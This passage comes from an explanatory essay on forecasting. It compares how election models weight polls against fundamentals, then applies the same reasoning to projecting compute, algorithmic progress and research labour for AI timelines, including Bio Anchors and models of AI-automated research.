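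The right weight for polls also depends on what is being predicted. Lock and Gelman gave polls from February 2008 a weight of only 6% in predicting the national vote. They gave the same polls a weight of about 40% in predicting each state's position relative to the country, because those positions change less during a campaign. Their national forecast was 53.6% for Obama, who won 53.7%, and they attributed the closeness to luck.

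### Equal weights

The PollyVote project, which ran the expert surveys described earlier, averages forecasts without estimating weights for them. In *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election*, Graefe, Jones and colleagues (2016) combine six kinds of forecast: polls, betting markets, regression models, expert judgement, checklists of factors such as the candidates' qualities, and surveys that ask people who they think will win. They average within each kind first and then across the six, so that a dozen regression models do not outweigh the single usable betting market.

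Proponents of equal weights argue that estimated weights contain errors of their own and that each method's accuracy varies from one election to the next. A plain average tends to be more accurate than one with estimated weights when it includes many forecasts and the ideal weights are close to equal.

In the worked example, equal weighting loses little accuracy just before the election but much more at long range. Ten days before the vote, a 50/50 average of the polls and fundamentals has a standard deviation of 1.37 points, against 1.35 for the best weights. At 200 days the figures are 3.8 and 2.0, so equal weighting nearly doubles the error. That loss depends on the assumption that polls are very unreliable at long range. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, the best weights at 200 days are close to equal.

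Across the six elections from 1992 to 2012, the PollyVote's average error was 2.4 points 100 days before the vote and 1.2 points 30 days before, though Graefe and colleagues calculated the forecasts for the first three elections afterwards. In September 2016 it put Clinton at 52.4% of the two-party vote. Its polls component put her at 52.1% and its regression models at 49.6%. Clinton won 51.1%, so the polls alone were slightly closer than the combined forecast.

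### Learning the weights from Senate races

There have been enough Senate elections to estimate from data how much weight to give polls and fundamentals. In *Polls, Context, and Time*, Chen, Garnett and Montgomery (2023) used 501 results and more than 7,900 polls from 1992 to 2018. Their model first uses polls to project each candidate's support on election day, assuming a roughly straight trend with smooth departures from it. A regression on past results then combines this projection with the state's partisan lean, the candidate's party and whether the candidate has held elected office.

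Each lead time had its own version of the model. The version for forecasting four weeks ahead, for example, was trained without any polls from the last four weeks of past campaigns, so that the regression could estimate how predictive polls of that age had been. As expected, polls received more weight as the election approached, and the other factors received less.

In tests that left out one election year at a time, the model correctly predicted the winner in 89% of races eight weeks ahead and 95% on election day. Its 95% intervals contained between 92% and 96% of the actual vote shares, while those from a version of Linzer's model adapted to the Senate contained only 50% to 55%. The comparison is a little unfair, since Linzer designed his model for presidential campaigns, which have far more polls, but it shows the danger of estimating uncertainty from polls without checking the estimates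 against election results.

Chen and colleagues also published a real forecast for 2020. It was wrong about two of 32 races, North Carolina and Maine, while The Economist's Senate model was wrong about four.

The 501 races come from only 14 election years, but the authors found that Senate results are much less correlated across states than presidential ones, so each race adds more information. The method is hard to apply to presidential elections, and it can't be used to forecast transformative AI because there are no past arrivals to learn the weights from.

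### The 2024 dispute over FiveThirtyEight

In July 2024, Biden was trailing Trump by about two points in national polls after a poor debate performance. Most forecasts had turned against Biden, and The Economist gave Trump a 75% chance of winning. But FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site owned by ABC News, gave Biden a 53% chance, up from before the debate. Allies who wanted Biden to stay in the race publicly cited that forecast.

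The most detailed criticism came from Silver (2024), in *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*. Nate Silver had founded FiveThirtyEight but by then published a rival forecast, which gave Biden a 28% chance of winning. His model put roughly 70% of the weight on polls and 30% on fundamentals. It had Biden two points behind in the polls and 2.5 points ahead on fundamentals, so it projected that he would lose the popular vote by about 0.6 points. FiveThirtyEight had Biden 1.9 points behind in the polls, 3.3 ahead on fundamentals and 2.6 ahead overall. Silver calculated that this implied a weight of about 15% on polls and 85% on fundamentals.

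Silver pointed out that FiveThirtyEight's chart showed a wider margin of error for the fundamentals than for the polls, so the fundamentals should have received less weight. The objection is strong under inverse-variance weighting, but Silver conceded that the chart may have left out the chance that the final polls would be wrong. He also argued that the site had estimated poll movement from campaigns going back to 1948, and that voters used to change their minds more readily than they do now.

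G. Elliott Morris, who had helped build The Economist's 2020 model, ran FiveThirtyEight's. Decision Desk HQ's *Biden's odds best since May in new 538 model* quotes him as saying that economic and political indicators pointed to a Biden win of about three points, and that the model was in effect "hedging our bet". In Tani (2024), *The only place Biden is winning*, an unnamed source approved by ABC News defended the model more fully, saying that polls had historically moved by seven or eight points between July and the election. The source added that the site had chosen this model because it did best on past elections.

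Gelman, who had worked on both FiveThirtyEight's model and The Economist's, defended the forecast in part. In *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), he argued that the central question was how far the polls might swing. A model's weights follow from its assumptions about errors, so a forecaster who gives the fundamentals 85% of the weight is allowing for large swings. Such swings have happened, and *whats gonna happen between now and november 5* (2024) reports that the polls moved by about nine points in the last 70 days of the 1976 campaign and about three in 1988. Gelman did not claim that either forecast was correct, but he thought odds near 50/50 were reasonable for someone who believed that 2024 could see similar movement.

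Silver had the stronger argument about swings, because polls in recent presidential campaigns had moved much less. In the worked example, a smaller monthly variance raises the polls' weight at 200 days from 18% to 58%. But FiveThirtyEight's caution was not unusual. Gelman noted that in August 2020, when Silver ran the site, its 95% interval for Florida ranged from Biden winning by 18 points to Trump winning by 14. In 2024, Silver complained about an interval for Pennsylvania that was only three points wider.

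FiveThirtyEight's forecast for Wisconsin was stranger. It expected Trump to lead the final polls there by 2.7 points, and its fundamentals had Biden ahead by 0.2, but its combined forecast had Biden ahead by 1.3, which no average of the two could produce. Gelman suspected a side effect of the way the model linked states, and one of his readers suggested how it could arise. If the model relied on fundamentals for the national vote but on polls for Wisconsin's position relative to the country, it would combine the parts of each that favoured Biden more. Lock and Gelman's results give some support to treating the national vote and states' relative positions differently, but a forecast that few people can follow is hard to check for mistakes.

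Biden withdrew on 21 July, and FiveThirtyEight took its model offline for nearly a month. According to Semafor's *538s model mystery*, the model returned giving Kamala Harris a 58% chance of winning, with significant changes that the site did not at first explain. FiveThirtyEight later said that the new model ran separate polls and fundamentals forecasts, then averaged them with weights that reflected the uncertainty of each at that lead time. The July forecast could not be checked against a result because Biden was not on the ballot in November, and a single outcome such as Trump's victory over Harris could not have refuted a 53% forecast anyway.

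### Centuries of elections

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to settle such disputes using forecasters' track records. They first compared forecasters with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. A forecaster who is right three times in four, as FiveThirtyEight was from 2008 to 2020, would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than the pundit. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

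Forecasters often reply that each election gives them about 50 state results to learn from. The trouble is that they tend to be right or wrong in many states at once. In a simplified case with $N$ states and $T$ elections, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single right-or-wrong call and $\rho$ is the correlation between calls in the same year. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states provide about as much information as five independent contests.

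Researchers simulated thousands of years of elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. It took 84 years of elections to show that this model was better than The Economist's when both were scored on their state probabilities, and more than 4,000 years when scored on the absolute error of their Electoral College forecasts. It would take even longer with real elections, because the simulation assumed that politics never changes.

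The actual record is just as inconclusive. From 2008 to 2020, poll-based forecasts missed the popular vote by 0.9 points on average, and a broad average of fundamentals forecasts missed it by 1.0. A forecaster choosing between Silver's 70/30 and FiveThirtyEight's 15/85 therefore has to rely mainly on arguments about how far opinion moves and how badly polls can miss.

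## Projecting compute, investment and research labour

Election forecasters can look up most of their fundamentals. The US government publishes second-quarter growth months before the vote, and the forecaster only has to work out what it implies for the result. Someone forecasting an AI milestone several years away has to forecast the fundamentals too, and usually does so by extending their past growth. For the next year or two, signed contracts and half-built data centres support these projections. Beyond about 2028, forecasters have little evidence except the trend.

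### Effective compute as a product

The physical compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on chips, how many operations a second each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Better algorithms then make each operation count for more. Multiplying the four growth rates gives the growth in effective compute:

$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{FLOP per dollar}} \times g_{\text{run length}} \times g_{\text{algorithms}}.$$

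This is an accounting identity, so it holds by definition as long as the chips stay equally busy. Forecasters can disagree only about the four numbers.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Those last two figures multiply to 5.2x, close to the growth in compute. Training costs already reflect run length, because a run that occupies the chips for longer costs more, so multiplying by run length as well would count it twice. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year, so spending on the hardware itself must have grown by about 3.5/1.4, or 2.5x, a year.

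That 2.5x falls between two direct estimates of how fast the cost of the largest computing clusters has grown. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses about 3x a year, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives 1.9x. The table's figure for algorithmic progress is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

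| Factor | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster | 2.5x | 1.9x to 3x in other estimates |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49x | 1.3x to 1.35x in older estimates |
| Length of the run | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.5x (90% interval) |
| *Physical training compute* | *5.2x* | *5x when measured directly* |
| Algorithmic progress | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |
| *Effective compute* | *52x* | *10x to 260x from algorithms alone* |

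Other forecasters get much lower totals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10x. Its hardware and investment figures match those in the table, but it has no separate factor for run length and assumes much slower algorithmic progress. Over four years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10,000 at 10x a year and about 7 million at 52x.

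The factors also affect one another. Suppose a developer fixes its chips and methods when training starts, while hardware and algorithms elsewhere improve at a continuous rate $r$. A run of $L$ years that finishes on a given date yields effective compute proportional to $L e^{-rL}$, which is greatest when $L = 1/r$. Runs longer than this lose more from outdated chips and methods than they gain from extra time. If hardware improves 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, $r$ is $\ln 4.05$, or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI used these inputs and expected runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. With the table's figures of 1.49x and 10x, the best length falls to 4.4 months.

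Training runs may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. If their length stays flat, physical compute grows 3.7x a year instead of 5.2x, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Analysts can count chips and read company accounts, but they cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually calculate it as the improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot attribute to extra workers or machines. If capability $C$ is the product of algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$, then $A = C/T$, so any error in measuring capability or compute affects the estimate of $A$.

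One common method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fits a line through them. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so each line has only a few points. In an extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4's performance about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which implies progress of $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold, a year. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. This uses more data, but a wrong assumption can distort the answer. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any time, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

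That assumption is clearly wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. Improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

Estimates also depend on the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of image classification in which the compute required halved every nine months, equivalent to 2.5x progress a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts many benchmarks on one scale and gets a higher rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of running a model at a given benchmark score, which fell 5x to 10x a year, then removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up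 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), averages many fitted lines using weights chosen by judgement.

| What the estimate holds fixed | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification accuracy | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Language-model performance after pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Score on a scale built from many benchmarks | 6x | 2x to 50x across model families |
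| Score when running a finished model | 3x | not given here |
| Level already reached by an earlier, larger model | 60x | 16x by a median instead |

Several of these figures are close to 3x, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) questions whether such estimates measure the same thing. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it, or vice versa. The 60x estimate concerns catching up with existing models, which is often easier than advancing beyond them. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and match it with little compute, but this does not produce a model better than any that already exists. A forecaster projecting the frontier should therefore not use 60x in the identity.

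Gains in algorithmic efficiency can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending both trends to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that yield larger gains as developers train larger models. However, the experiments went no higher than $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the largest gains are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

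*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme version of this dependence with

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

With $A = 100$ and $T = 10$, capability is 100. Doubling $A$ leaves it at 100, while doubling $T$ raises it to 400. If AI is even partly like this, a rate of algorithmic progress measured while compute grew 5x a year would not hold once compute growth slowed.

Better training data may explain another large part of the measured gains. Ho points out that progress of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Companies have also spent billions on selecting, buying and generating data. Ho still settles on 10x as a rate that includes post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Published estimates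 do not fully capture the gains from that stage. This figure is one researcher's judgement, so forecasters should also run a structural model with 3x. Assuming too low a rate may have made Ajeya Cotra's original forecast, which had a median around 2050, over a decade too late.

### Research labour

Research labour contributes through algorithmic progress, as researchers find better methods, so it does not appear in the identity. Structural models that simulate this process need labour as a separate input, but very little information about it is public.

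*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of roughly 140% a year in AI laboratories' headcount since the release of ChatGPT, based on Epoch AI's data. That is 2.4x a year, somewhat faster than the annual doubling in Kwa's model. But headcount includes salespeople and lawyers, and the laboratories do not publish a count of researchers. The same paper mentions an estimate of 110% for software researchers, which came from calibrating another model rather than from a count.

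Spending figures don't help much either. When Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. The postings may show where the companies want to expand, but not how many people they employ.

AI labour is growing faster than human labour, though nobody has a good unit for measuring it. As one sign of this growth, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, as Globaia summarises it, found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or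 3x. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. These findings about AI's effect on research are hard to convert into a number of extra researchers.

A forecaster could instead estimate how many AI workers the available chips could run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate of 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, based on the memory shipped through 2027. Most of those chips will serve customers, and adding researchers does not speed up work that has to be done in sequence. Because AI workers run on the same chips that a compute projection counts, a model that projects compute and AI labour separately may count some growth twice.

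### What could bend the lines by 2030

*AI in 2030* argues that forecasters should assume recent growth will continue unless they find an obvious reason it cannot. It extends the trend in training compute to project runs of $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030, about 1,000 times the largest when the report appeared. It finds no obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before then, though more recent evidence gives some reasons for doubt.

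The International Energy Agency (IEA) put data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) projected 950 for 2030. The IEA's November 2026 outlook raised that projection to about 1,000, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). The newer projection implies growth of about 16% a year, much slower than the growth in AI compute, partly because the total includes ordinary data centres and newer chips do more work per watt.

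Individual training runs could hit a limit sooner. The power they use grows 2.1x a year by Epoch AI's estimate, and at that rate the largest run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts. According to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), the IEA's November outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a projected total capacity of around 50 gigawatts, so one such run would need a fifth of it. Grids are the main bottleneck, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines among the constraints that take years to resolve. Developers can spread a run over several sites or generate their own power, but Epoch AI accepts that runs above a few gigawatts may be unachievable by 2030. If the largest run had 3 gigawatts instead of 10, it would use about 3.3 times less compute, which would put it less than one year behind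 the compute trend.

**Chips.** The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the limits on production in 2025 to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging rather than to the processor. The memory feeds data to the processor, and packaging joins them. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. A shortage can affect two factors in the identity at once, since it limits how many chips a developer can buy and raises the price of each.

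The leading AI companies' compute has so far grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

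Keeping up 4x growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. This spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The largest cloud companies were also on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

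**Data.** Training datasets have grown about 2.7x a year, and if that trend continues, developers could run out of public human-written text before 2030. The most likely substitute is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. DeepSeek's R1, for example, used tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-made problems to generate trillions of tokens for its reasoning training. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In other fields, a data shortage could reduce what each extra unit of compute achieves, even if it doesn't slow the growth of compute.

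### How far ahead contracts reach

A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which means much of the capacity for 2028 is already visible. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2x a year, less than the 3.7x a year that hardware must contribute to sustain the training trend. To stay on trend, developers would have to combine sites or use larger ones that are not yet public.

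Contracts extend further. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. If its annual spending doubled each year, it would use up the commitments in about three and a half years, and at its recent 4x growth, in a little over two. The commitments are therefore good evidence that Anthropic plans to keep growing quickly, but weaker evidence that it will, because they are about 13 times its annualised revenue of $68 billion and it may have to renegotiate them if sales disappoint.

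Epoch AI's 2025 projection puts the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 at $200 billion if the trend continues, $30 billion if AI disappoints investors and $1 trillion if investors come to expect widespread automation. Epoch AI first drew the upper two paths higher, but lowered them after adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and finding the total unreasonable. Abramowitz made a similar correction when he dropped the growth term from his 2020 election forecast.

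## Turning inputs into a date

To get a date from projections of compute and labour, a forecaster has to decide how much of these inputs transformative AI needs. The simplest structural models use a threshold of effective compute and estimate the year in which a developer will reach it. More elaborate models also include AI doing part of the research, which usually brings the date forward.

### The threshold method

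Ajeya Cotra built the best-known threshold model in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. The report became known as Bio Anchors because Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs as a child grows up. Another was the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Others assumed a neural network comparable to the brain and varied how far ahead it had to plan, from seconds to years. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined estimates from the six anchors covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra weighted the anchors and merged them into one probability distribution.

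The other half of the report projected how much effective compute developers would have. Suppose they have $C_0$ today, the amount grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and transformative AI needs $E$. The available compute reaches the requirement after

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(E/C_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

years. The top of the fraction is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, and the bottom is the number covered each year. Because Cotra had a range of requirements, the result was a range of dates. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives them as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

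The date is not very sensitive to the requirement, $E$. If effective compute grows 3.6x a year, a tenfold error in $E$ moves the date by only 1.8 years. An error in the growth rate matters more when the requirement is many orders of magnitude away, because it changes the time needed for each one. The low sensitivity to $E$ is one reason the stranger anchors did little harm to the forecast. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the human brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast.

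### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Alexander's retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Both modellers were close on spending and the price of computing power. Their larger mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or 3x. A smaller mistake was that they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Together, their assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, while the newer data gave 10.7x.

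At 3.6x growth a year, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes $6/0.556$, or 10.8 years. At 10.7x, it takes $6/1.029$, or 5.8 years. Alexander puts the gap in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude, which doubles both times and makes the difference between them nearly a decade. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Correcting that input alone raises growth from 3.6x to about 8.3x a year and cuts the time to close a six-order gap to 6.5 years.

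Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best model of 2019 could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which is 1.7x progress a year. Cotra assumed it would halve more slowly, every two to three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the simple gains. On a logarithmic scale, nearly a third of the error came from Cotra's cautious adjustment and the rest from the study's narrow subject.

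Cotra wrote in the report that she had studied this component least. The forecast was still too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had identified the cause a few years earlier. Cotra used a wide distribution for the requirement but single values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which compute became cheaper. A range of 1.3x to 3x for algorithmic progress would have given much more weight to early dates, even with a median of 2052.

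### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the anchors held no useful information at all. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI in the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of computation. In his view, the date depends on what researchers know and on how much hardware a mind needs at that level of knowledge, but forecasters had no graph of either and graphed available hardware instead.

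Yudkowsky also expected developers to reach human-level AI by a route that Cotra had not modelled, because they would have thirty years to look for the method that needs the fewest resources.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a loose upper bound in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argued that once developers could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody would probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper way. A new route would therefore make the date earlier, but the calculation would still be useful. As for the brain's 20 watts, Karnofsky replied that energy would also be a reasonable anchor if AI had improved systematically as it used more energy, and if it had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's energy use. Computation did seem to follow such a pattern.

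The reply about computation is convincing, but defending the report as an upper bound makes it less informative. A bound in the 2050s is compatible with AI next year, in 2030 or in 2040, so it does little to help anyone choose between those dates. Cotra also saw the median as a rough central estimate rather than purely a bound, because she thought that missing data, testing and regulation could delay AI even after the compute was affordable, while cheaper routes could bring it forward.

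The two also disagreed about past forecasts. Yudkowsky cited a half-joking law, credited to Charles Platt, that AI is always thirty years away, and noted that a 2020 report with a median around 2050 fitted it exactly. In an early forecast of this kind, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's estimated ten trillion operations a second. Yudkowsky thought people kept repeating a method that had failed. Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast was impressive for one made decades ahead with no roadmap, especially if AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, and he doubted that past forecasts followed Platt's law very closely.

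Events so far partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Alexander finds that AI has kept improving with effective compute and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. This supports Cotra's choice of what to measure and counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that a scaled-up version of the GPT design of the time would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Yudkowsky was still right to expect an earlier date, because he had allowed for deep learning succeeding quickly as well as for something replacing it. The models that arrived in 2024, which use extra computation to reason before answering, are harder to judge. Alexander thinks they changed the trend too little to undermine Cotra's model, but they did open a new way to turn computation into ability, which is roughly what Yudkowsky said would happen.

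A blogger known as Nostalgebraist complained instead that the whole report, for all its detail, rested on the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. With no improvement in hardware prices after 2020, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. With Cotra's full projection it gave 78%. One would expect a difference of about that size, roughly six percentage points for each order of magnitude, because the projection made computing power almost ten million times cheaper and the model's estimate of the computing power required was spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude. The price assumption also matters far less for the next 20 years than for the year 2100.

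In the same critique, Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong components. He was right, and six years later this looks like the most useful criticism anyone made of the report.

### Letting AI speed up the research

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up AI research. Davidson added this feedback in 2023, in a model that divides hardware and software research into many tasks. AI can do a fifth of the tasks at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level, which Davidson put at $10^{36}$ FLOP, following Bio Anchors. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute reaches the higher level sooner than it would without the feedback. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

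When Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, the date moved to 2030, partly because inputs were growing faster. Crox also lowered the training requirement from $10^{36}$ to about $10^{32}$ FLOP, because AI could already do an estimated 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. In the simple threshold formula, that reduction moves the date almost four years earlier at 10.7x growth. Alexander finds it encouraging that the new date matches current opinion, but this agreement is weak support because other forecasters have seen the same recent progress and the 2030 date can't be checked yet.

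Thomas Kwa's model for METR shows the feedback more clearly because it has only two equations:

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \frac{L^{\alpha}\, C^{\zeta}}{(1-f)^{\alpha}\, S^{\beta}}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{\text{hac}}/(CS)\right)^{v}}$$

$S'$ is the rate at which software efficiency is rising, so $S'/S$ is its proportional growth rate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Software efficiency, which multiplies physical compute | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
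| $C$ | Physical compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing |
| $L$ | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| $f$ | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| $\alpha$ | Returns to extra labour | 12% to 35% of $\alpha + \zeta$ |
| $\zeta$ | Returns to extra compute | $\alpha + \zeta$ is 0.8 to 1 |
| $\beta$ | How quickly further software gains become harder | 0.3 to 1 |
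| $v$ | How fast gains in effective compute become automation | $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| $E_{\text{hac}}$ | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from $f$ in January 2026 |

The first equation describes research. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its own tasks so quickly that only the human tasks limit the pace of research, and that no amount of AI work can replace them. The second equation converts effective compute, $CS$, into the share of tasks that AI can do. This share rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again as it approaches but never reaches 100%.

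### A worked run

Suppose that AI could do 40% of the tasks in January 2026, that effective compute grows 13x a year (2.6x from chips and 5x from software) and that $1/v$ is 3. The second equation is easiest to handle through the odds, $f/(1-f)$, because their logarithm rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. At 40% automation the logarithm of the odds is $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. At 99% it is $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$. The difference is 5.0, and with $1/v = 3$ effective compute has to rise by $5.0 \times 3 = 15.0$ on the natural logarithmic scale, or about 3.3 million-fold. Growth of 13x a year adds $\ln 13 = 2.565$ each year, so the wait is

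$$\frac{15.0}{2.565} \approx 5.9 \text{ years},$$

which ends in November 2031.

| January | Effective compute (2026 = 1) | Share of tasks automated | People per remaining task, relative to no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 40% | 1.7x |
| 2027 | 13 | 61% | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 169 | 79% | 4.7x |
| 2029 | 2,197 | 90% | 9.7x |
| 2030 | 28,561 | 95% | 21x |
| 2031 | 371,293 | 98% | 49x |
| 2032 | 4.8 million | 99.1% | 114x |

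AI gets from 40% to 90% in three years and then takes almost three more to reach 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 2.7 years at the same pace, so a forecaster who means "all" rather than "nearly all" will get a much later date.

This run fixes software growth at 5x a year, whereas in the full model it depends on the first equation. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges ($\alpha = 0.21$, $\zeta = 0.69$, $\beta = 0.65$), after a year of such growth, more compute multiplies the next year's growth rate by 1.93, more people by 1.16 and further automation by only 1.10, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements divides it by 2.85. The rate falls by about 14%, so software efficiency then grows roughly 4x a year instead of 5x. Automation matters more later, but in this model it mainly keeps progress from slowing down. Most of the growth in research output comes directly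 from compute.

METR found that the relative weight given to labour and compute hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly. The parameters that matter most are $\beta$ and $1/v$. In the simplified run, raising $1/v$ from 1.5 to 4.2 lengthens the wait from 2.9 years to 8.2. Starting from 25% or 50% automation instead of 40% changes the wait by less than a year.

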